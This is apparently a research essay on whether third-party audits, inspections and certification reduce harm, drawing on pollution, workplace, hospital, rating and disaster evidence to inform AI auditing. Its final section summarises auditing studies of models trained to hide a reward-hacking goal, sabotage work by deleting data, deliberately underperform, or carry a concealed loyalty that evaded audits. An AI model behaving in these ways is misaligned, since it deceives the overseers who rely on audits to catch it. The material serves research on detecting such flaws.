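| Shopping for ratings | Yes, at least some of them | More shopping, unless someone else picks the auditor or all reports become public |
| Legitimacy | No, but few people look closely | Fast adoption, little change in daily work and more auditing after each failure |

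Only the shopping model depends on overly trusting buyers, so published evidence about auditors should help most there. In the other models, a service can survive even among people who fully understand it.

In several of these models, the buyer's option to go without the service limits prices. A legal requirement to buy removes that option. Clients of an expensive fund manager can invest less, but a developer that must have one audit a year can only look for a cheaper auditor. If developers only want proof of compliance, they will treat auditors as interchangeable, and θ will be close to zero. Competition should then push fees down towards the cost of the least work that the law accepts.

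A law can also improve on a voluntary market by specifying what the report must contain. *Coarse Grades* compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label for large appliances gives the appliance's energy use and expected running cost. A voluntary certifier has to worry that such detail will scare manufacturers away, but a regulator can require it.

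Illinois's compulsory annual audits may show which economic models best fit AI assurance. If developers often change auditors after a critical report, they are probably shopping for a more lenient one. If they stay with one well-known firm even though cheaper rivals find just as many flaws planted as a test, trust or legitimacy would be a better explanation.

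## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

If audits are unreliable because clients shop for lenient auditors, reports should become more accurate when someone else picks the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial compared auditors' reports with independent measurements of the same pollutants, then measured whether the audited factories reduced their emissions. The results cover all three levels of efficacy, if lower emissions count as less harm.

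### How the audits worked before the trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring yearly audits of plants with a high potential for pollution. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

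Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

### What the trial changed

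The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
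3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the back-checks but not which plants would get one.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

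To score accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

Each auditor's score was the average of two averages, one for the water results and one for the air results. A score of zero meant the auditor matched the back-checks overall, and a negative score meant the auditor reported too little pollution. An auditor could in principle offset a low reading for one pollutant with a high one for another, but few had any reason to report too much.

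### False reports just under the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The largest discrepancies were in soot and dust from boilers, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings.

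The back-checks did not show the auditors' cluster of readings just under the limit. They would have shown it if plants had cleaned up exactly as much as the law required, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants already met. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Inventing a reading just under the limit was cheaper than taking a real measurement, so even plants that met the limit got uninformative audits.

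The pattern was similar, though less extreme, across all the pollutants. These shares follow from the paper's regression estimates:

| Share of readings | Old system, auditors | Old system, back-checks | New system, auditors | New system, back-checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just under it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

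Under the old system, auditors passed 29 percentage points more readings than the back-checks did. Under the new system, the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. The gap under the old system may not be typical of all audits in Gujarat, because the researchers gave priority to back-checking plants whose auditors also worked in the new system.

However, that choice made it possible to compare the same firm's work in both systems, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both during the second year. Across both years of reports, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. A registry that vets AI auditors for integrity could admit firms that behave well on one contract and badly on another.

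The three-year limit on serving the same plant had not kept auditors honest either, because an auditor who had to leave one client still needed a reputation for leniency to win the next. The Gujarat records suggest that compulsory rotation, which three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission once recommended for company auditors, does little good if clients still choose their auditors.

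### What happened to emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had not filed audit reports. This mattered because roughly 30% of plants in each group filed none in a given year, and the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to file. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

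The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The plants that cut their pollution were mostly those far above the limit, and many remained above it afterwards. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the Board punished violations, which made an accurate report a serious threat only to the worst polluters. The Board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

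The size of the drop in emissions is less certain than the improvement in reporting. The estimate uses only about half of the plants, because the others were also in a separate experiment on inspections. It also depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

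The plants probably responded because the Board could shut them down. An equally accurate audit under the voluntary White House accord might affect companies' behavior much less.

### Which part of the package mattered

The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Testing every combination of the four parts would have divided the 473 plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few for reliable estimates. There are some clues about each part's contribution, though.

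Auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the start, a year before their pay depended on accuracy, so assignment, flat fees and back-checks must have had some effect without accuracy pay. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus helped. But at about the same time, more audit firms had joined the new system, and the researchers had shown auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings. An auditor who sees a bad score may become more careful even without a bonus.

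There is also tentative evidence that back-checks make auditors' reports more accurate. When the colleges began checking plants in the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client checked reported more accurately at other plants in that system, probably because they realised that those reports might be checked too.

Higher pay alone seems the weakest explanation for why most auditors stopped inventing readings. Doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor could have made more money by keeping the higher fee and continuing to invent readings. The back-checks and the risk of losing future work presumably deterred most of them.

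The parts of the Gujarat reform also seem to depend on each other. If clients still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business, which works against the back-checks. If a regulator assigns auditors but lets clients negotiate the fee, the price may fall below the cost of a real audit. And if nobody repeats the measurements, even an assigned auditor can take bribes. A government that copied only the cheapest part of the reform for AI audits should not expect the same results.

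### More inspections without better targeting

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested the simpler remedy of sending more government inspectors in Gujarat over the same period. The experiment covered 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit trial. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a random half of the plants and required the regulator to assign the additional visits at random.

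According to *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, the share of pollution readings within the limit rose only slightly, by 3.7 percentage points from about 61%, and the increase was barely statistically significant by a lenient test. Plants that received both the extra inspections and the reformed audits did no better on this measure than plants that received only one, though the estimate is imprecise. A letter reminding plants of their legal duties had no significant effect.

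This doesn't show that inspections are useless, because the regulator was already sending its own inspectors where they were most likely to find serious violations. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. The officials' suspicions had some basis. Plants that were more than five times over the limit in the researchers' private survey got about 0.7 more inspections in the following year than compliant plants, even though the regulator never saw the survey.

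Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also conclude that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Anyone designing AI audits therefore faces a dilemma. Random checks give the least biased estimate of how common a problem is, but much of the effort goes to clients with little to fix. A regulator could target most of its checks at clients it suspects and choose a small share at random to find problems it would otherwise miss.

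### Workplace inspections and injuries

Random inspections did better in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that it had not. All were in dangerous industries, and the study covered 1996 to 2006.

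Levine (2012) explained to a congressional committee why ordinary records are misleading about the effect of inspections. Inspectors often visit after a serious accident, so inspected workplaces have more injuries than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, so the inspector may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway. Inspectors also make employers log injuries more completely, so a successful inspection can appear to cause more injuries. The researchers used workers' compensation claims instead of employers' logs.

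Injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26% in the inspected firms, relative to the comparison group. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years. The inspected firms had no detectable loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness, and slightly more of them survived than in the comparison group.

The study's design is weaker than its title suggests. A review by the US Department of Labor points out that the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited, so the comparison group may have included firms they chose to skip. The department rated the causal evidence as moderate, though it noted that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections. The same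 three researchers later avoided the matching problem by running a randomised trial of federal inspections, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*.

The estimates of money saved deserve more caution than the injury figures. A 26% fall in claims was worth about $33,000 per firm over five years. Levine's larger estimate of $98,000 to $197,000 adds indirect costs, such as lost production, estimated from an insurer's survey of business executives.

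Targeting may matter for workplaces too. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper on US workplace inspections, used machine learning to predict where inspections would do the most good. It estimated that better targeting could prevent 66% more injuries at inspected workplaces for the same cost. Like the factor of three in Gujarat, this estimate comes from simulating a policy that nobody had yet tried.

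The California study is still good evidence that checking can reduce harm, which is the outcome people care about. But it measured the effect of government inspectors who could impose penalties, so it provides little evidence about auditors hired by the companies they audit.

### Applying these designs to AI

Levine's testimony includes an example of how selection can make a useless safety method look effective. The US government gives special recognition to employers with good safety programmes. Members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a low injury rate is a condition of joining. If 100 firms adopted a useless safety method, some would have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those could join. The members' records would then show a large improvement. An AI certifier that accepted only developers without recent incidents could appear to improve safety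 for the same reason.

Random assignment removes this problem, but it needs enough participants. Suppose a regulator picked three of the six companies in the White House accord at random, assigned auditors to them, and let the other three choose their own. Even the clearest possible result, in which all three companies with assigned auditors did better than the other three, would occur by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three companies from six. A trial among the many businesses that sell AI agents would have a better chance of detecting an effect, as would one that randomly assigned auditors to individual models or tasks.

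AI auditors need much more time than pollution auditors to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators assign auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. But longer appointments would give auditors and clients more time to become friendly, and the Gujarat trial was too short to show whether even the back-checkers would eventually start colluding with auditors.

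The back-check is the hardest part to copy. Two competent teams should get similar soot readings, which can be compared with a legal limit. But two red teams may honestly find different flaws in the same model, so a missed flaw doesn't prove the first team was careless. A regulator could instead plant a flaw. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman that proposes something similar, with whoever hires the checker secretly changing the thing under inspection to see whether the checker reports it. Their own study used back-checks because pollution already varied enough on its own.

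AI audits are easier to recheck than audits of smoke and waste water in one respect, because an exact copy of the model can be kept. Gujarat's back-checkers typically arrived ten days after the auditor, when the plant might have been running differently. A second AI auditor could test the same version of the model under the same conditions, if the developer had saved it and gave both auditors the same access.

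## What certification has achieved and where it has failed

Few researchers have tested certification in a randomised trial like the one in Gujarat. Most of the evidence comes from comparing firms that chose to get certified with firms that did not, and the results conflict. Websites with a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it, certified workplaces had fewer injuries than uncertified ones, and the results for hospitals were somewhere in between.

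Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between certifiers, because some check much more than others. The rest may come from selection, because certain kinds of firms are more likely to seek a certificate. As in Levine's example, a worthless certificate will look effective if mostly careful firms get it. A useful certificate can look harmful if firms apply for it to repair a bad reputation. Selection matters less to a customer, who only wants to know whether certified firms are safer, than to a regulator considering compulsory certification, who needs to know whether getting a certificate makes a firm safer.

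### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal, which companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a firm that tested websites with software. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and looked for spyware. Among popular websites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of the roughly 528,000 without one.

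A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, so a well-informed visitor would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it. The result held after Edelman allowed for popularity and type of site, and also among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman was trying to measure which kinds of sites get the seal, so selection doesn't undermine the study. The difference could arise without the seal making any site worse, because dubious sites had a lot to gain from it and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves.

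TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. That is compatible with Edelman's numbers. A site could rewrite its privacy policy to satisfy TRUSTe and go on flooding its users with email, since TRUSTe's rules set no limit on how much it sent. SiteAdvisor tested for what annoys visitors, which was not quite what TRUSTe had promised to check. (Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

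TRUSTe's record of enforcing its own rules is hard to defend. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It revoked two certificates in ten years. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it advertised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, accepted only members of a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate among other sites. This is encouraging, but the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 of these certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants, so its stricter standards did not make it the market leader.

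Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived because visitors learn slowly. Its first members were reputable companies, and SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 61 sites on TRUSTe's July 1998 list as untrustworthy. By January 2006 the list had 1,554 sites, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy. The newer members benefited from the reputation that earlier members had built. TRUSTe's clients could also measure the seal's effect on sales by showing it to a random half of their visitors, but nobody routinely measured its effect on safety. An AI company could test how an audit badge affects sales in the same way.

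### Hospitals that paid an accreditor

American hospitals must pass regular inspections to receive money from Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most older people. About three quarters pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, and the rest have a state agency inspect them. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using 4.2 million admissions of Medicare patients in 2014. These are the results after adjustment for differences in patients and hospitals:

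| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant by the study's standard. Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality, which is a little too strong. The gap in deaths among medical patients, if real, would mean one fewer death for every 250 patients. It would have been significant at the usual 5% level, but the researchers had set a stricter threshold because they were testing several outcomes.

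Lam and colleagues expected hospitals with more money to choose accreditation, which would make accreditation look better than it is. Most of the state-inspected hospitals were rural, and 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited hospitals. The researchers adjusted for size and location and compared hospitals within the same region, but a difference that large is difficult to remove entirely.

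Every hospital in the study had some kind of inspection, so the results show only that a check the hospital pays for had little advantage over a government one. They can't show that inspections are useless. The choice of private accreditor didn't seem to matter much either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares the Joint Commission, which visits every 18 to 36 months, with DNV, which visits every year. Of 24 outcomes, one differed significantly, which is about as many as chance would produce if the two were equally good.

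Many published studies favour accreditation. In a column for the American College of Surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) counted 170 articles with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a literature review, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five reported none. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because many studies with the same selection problem are not much better than one. Pellegrini argues that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That is fair to the accreditors, but patients would probably still want to know about death rates.

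Following the same hospitals over time should give a better answer. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* covers 962 public hospitals, 542 of which were accredited by 2017. It concluded that accreditation had not improved quality, even though the average death rate at the accredited hospitals was about an eighth lower after accreditation than before. An accreditor could easily have advertised that drop as a success. The hospitals that gained accreditation had also started with a higher death rate than the others, the opposite of the selection Lam and colleagues expected in the US.

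A study by Barnett and colleagues, which Lam and colleagues cite, found that patients admitted during the week of a surprise Joint Commission visit were less likely to die, but that mortality then returned to its usual level. The staff could apparently provide better care but did so only during the inspection, which may help explain why the benefits are so hard to find.

### Certified safety and environmental systems

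The most favourable evidence comes from OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety at work. It requires an employer to have certain procedures but does not require a low injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. Certified workplaces were safer, partly because safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification.

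To separate this from the certificate's own effect, the researchers matched each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in both. If a certified plant goes from ten injuries a year to seven while its match goes from ten to nine, the method attributes two of the three avoided injuries to certification, because one would probably have been avoided anyway. By this method, certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

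This is much better than comparing certified and uncertified firms at a single moment, but matching accounts only for differences researchers can observe. A plant might apply for a certificate just after hiring a good safety manager who would have reduced injuries without it. The sample was also smaller than the full set of data supplied. Ten certification bodies provided just over 1,300 certifications, according to LRQA's *The Future in Focus*, but BSI's *Prioritizing people* puts the number of certified workplaces in the analysis at roughly 300. LRQA and BSI both sell certification, but the ten certifiers deserve some credit for sharing records that could have shown it had no effect.

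*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found better safety after certification at 211 listed US manufacturers. Sales growth, productivity and profits improved too. Good safety management may help with all of these, but firms may also get certified when their performance is already improving.

Results for the same standard were less favorable in Spain. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and the others had 62. The rates for serious accidents were 0.8 and 1.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Fatal accidents were more frequent at certified firms, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees compared with 0.05 at the rest.

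The high figure for deaths is probably unreliable. If each firm counts equally in the average, one death at a firm with ten employees counts as 100 per 1,000, and about eleven such deaths would account for the whole rate among certified firms. A more reliable finding is that, across 51 industries, certificates were more common where minor and serious accidents were more common. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues think that firms in dangerous industries often want the certificate for their image and may change little in practice.

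The American and Spanish results could both be right if builders seek certificates more often than banks do, and the builders who seek them are safer than other builders. Certified firms would then look more dangerous than uncertified ones in a comparison across industries, but safer in a comparison within construction. The Spanish survey measured each firm only once, so it could not show whether accidents fell after certification.

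The environmental standard ISO 14001 similarly requires a certified site to review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems, but not to meet a particular pollution target. Even firms with poor records of legal compliance can join. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 US sites regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified sites complied with the law better than they would have without the certificate. The analysis accounted for each site's earlier compliance and for the possibility that its record influenced the decision to join. *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion study of more than 3,000 sites, found that certified sites reduced their emissions more than others did.

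Potoski and Prakash suggest two reasons why certification might improve compliance with the law: sites that break the law out of ignorance learn what it requires, and outside auditors make deliberate violations harder to hide. They had no direct evidence for either. A later study of US makers of transport equipment, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, found a narrower benefit. Certification reduced on-site toxic releases only at the most polluting 10% of factories, and it did not reduce releases elsewhere.

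If these positive results are right, preparing for a certificate can reduce harm even when the certifier finds few flaws. ISO 14001 cost a site between $25,000 and more than $100,000 to set up and audit, so joining was a serious commitment. An AI certificate could work the same way if it required procedures that make AI systems safer. That condition is less certain to be met for AI than in a factory, where people have long known that machine guards prevent injuries.

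### How factory audits depend on the auditor

Clothing and electronics brands often pay for audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories, or make the factories pay. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large firm carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results.

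The average factory audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, and 4% fewer if someone on the team had audited the factory before. Compared with all-male teams, all-female teams reported 6% more violations and mixed teams 7% more. Teams also reported about 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken, but a graduate degree made no clear difference. A regulator choosing AI auditors might therefore learn more from their practical training than from their degrees.

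None of these effects is large, but an ideal measurement would not depend on the auditor. The payment effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, perhaps because one firm did all the audits and brands nearly always decided which factories it would visit, so factories had less chance to seek out a lenient auditor. Since nobody repeated the audits independently, the data can't show how many violations all the auditors missed.

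The researchers ruled out selection because the auditing firm assigned staff mostly by language and availability, and interviews suggested that brands did not consider a factory's record when deciding who paid. Interviews are weaker evidence than random assignment, so the payment effect is a little less certain than the large sample suggests.

Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards against some of the same pressures on AI auditors. They want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The factory results give modest support to changing who pays, and also suggest rotating individual auditors, even though newcomers need time to learn how a company works.

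### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Their grades are unusually easy to check, because the borrower eventually repays or defaults. Investors used to pay for ratings through subscriptions, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974.

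*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of 797 corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. For part of that period, only Moody's charged issuers, which created a natural experiment. During that time, Moody's ratings were higher on average than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase came in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where an agency would have the most reason to be generous.

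Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a change in the kind of company issuing them could not explain the result. S&P's higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since it may have been too harsh before 1974. But it would be a strange coincidence if S&P had corrected this in the same year it changed who paid for its ratings, and mainly for the bonds that earned it the highest fees.

Ratings of mortgage securities failed much more badly. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments, and rating agencies gave the safest-looking claims their top grade, AAA. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given this grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. 83% of those it rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

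The fees were not the only cause. The commission also blamed poor computer models, and an agency that honestly underestimated the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices would have made many of the same mistakes. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) provides better evidence of bias. It examines 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of debts that often included mortgage securities. A leading agency frequently gave the AAA grade to a larger share of a bundle than its own main model supported. The bundles with the largest adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, but they should have done better if the analysts had based the adjustments on sound information missing from the model.

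S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government and several states over its ratings, but issuers continued to pay for most ratings. Regulations had long used ratings to limit what banks and other investors could hold, so issuers needed ratings regardless of the agency's reputation.

### Three failures with a certificate

Reports on single disasters can show how a certifier came to miss or ignore a danger, which large samples seldom reveal. But because nobody investigates the certified dams that hold, we can't use these reports to estimate how often certifiers miss or ignore dangers.

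The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and the implants' design documents, and PIP needed this approval to sell the implants in the European Union. PIP then filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in the documents. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

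In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on any evidence that a device might not meet the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found the firm negligent.

In 2012 auditors certified that a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there. Short and colleagues note that locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them. The standard already covered emergency exits, so a broader certificate would not have helped. Someone needed to try the doors on an ordinary working day. In 2019 a German court dismissed a claim against the factory's main customer because it came too late, and in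 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of arson. Neither decision settled whether the auditors had done their job.

In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed in Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The Brazilian branch of TÜV SÜD, a German firm, had declared it stable the year before. The declaration did not cover where the dam's owner, Vale, had put its offices and canteen, which were in the path of the mud.

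Unlike PIP's certifier, TÜV SÜD had seen signs of the problem at Brumadinho. Engineers divide a dam's strength by the load on it to get a safety factor, and a dam is expected to fail when this drops below 1. TÜV SÜD's analysis gave about 1.09, while a common recommendation was at least 1.3. Prosecutors alleged that Vale had turned to TÜV SÜD after another firm refused to certify the dam. In 2020 they charged both companies and 16 people, five of them from TÜV SÜD, which denied responsibility. Vale settled with the state of Minas Gerais for about $7 billion in 2021, but the settlement did not decide whether the certifier was to blame. A better test would have made little difference, because the auditors already had a worrying result and certified the dam anyway.

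## Tests of whether AI red teaming and evaluations find real flaws

The engineers who certified the Brumadinho dam at least had a test that gave a clear warning. An AI auditor's tests may give none, and counting disasters will not reveal this soon. Suppose that 10% of unaudited AI developers have a serious incident in a given year, and that audits would cut this to 5%. A study comparing audited and unaudited developers needs about this many developer-years in each group:

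n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The rates p₁ and p₂ are 10% and 5%. Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Each group therefore needs 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430, company-years of data. If three of the six companies in the White House accord had audits and three did not, collecting the data would take more than 140 years. Halving the rate would be a very good result for an audit, and a smaller effect would take even longer to detect.

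Testing with planted flaws can give an answer much sooner. By the same formula, distinguishing an auditor who finds 60% of flaws from one who finds 80% takes 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 planted flaws per auditor. This test measures only the first level of efficacy, but an audit that can't find flaws is unlikely to change what developers do or to reduce harm.

### Human auditors and hidden flaws

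After surveying industry cases and research papers, Feffer and Sinha (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red teaming as a cure for every AI risk came close to "security theater". Researchers have since begun to test auditors more directly with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw and another tries to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring system, and to conceal that goal. Three of four teams of human auditors found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the result is consistent with any true success rate between about 20% and 99%. Auditors can't play again once they know the answer, and there are few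 experts to replace them.

AI auditors can repeat a game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many copies raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the auditor, so both figures may be too high. Tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings were key to solving the game. An auditor at AAL-1, the highest level of current practice, would probably have neither kind of tool.

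Anthropic has also tested a lighter version of the audit it runs before releasing a model (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. The researcher classified all five models correctly. Guessing would do that one time in 32, but the researcher had also found examples of actual sabotage, so luck probably doesn't explain the result.

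Without the human, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when condensing thousands of conversations into a summary and average scores. An outside auditor who receives only a developer's summary could miss a flaw in the same way. The test was also fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

Auditors did much worse when the other team was trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI. Auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission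 to train the models, they classified two correctly, while random guessing would average 2.5.

Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and a developer's honest mistake should be easier to find than a deliberate deception. In the game, training on a single correct answer also brought out the full ability of both underperformers, although it sometimes improved honest models too. A developer may therefore be able to remove this flaw without knowing which models have it.

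*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an even clearer failure. Auditors could only converse with the models, some of which had a planted loyalty that appeared in narrow circumstances. Five standard techniques never detected the loyalty until the auditors learned whom the models served.

### Scoring audit methods on 56 models

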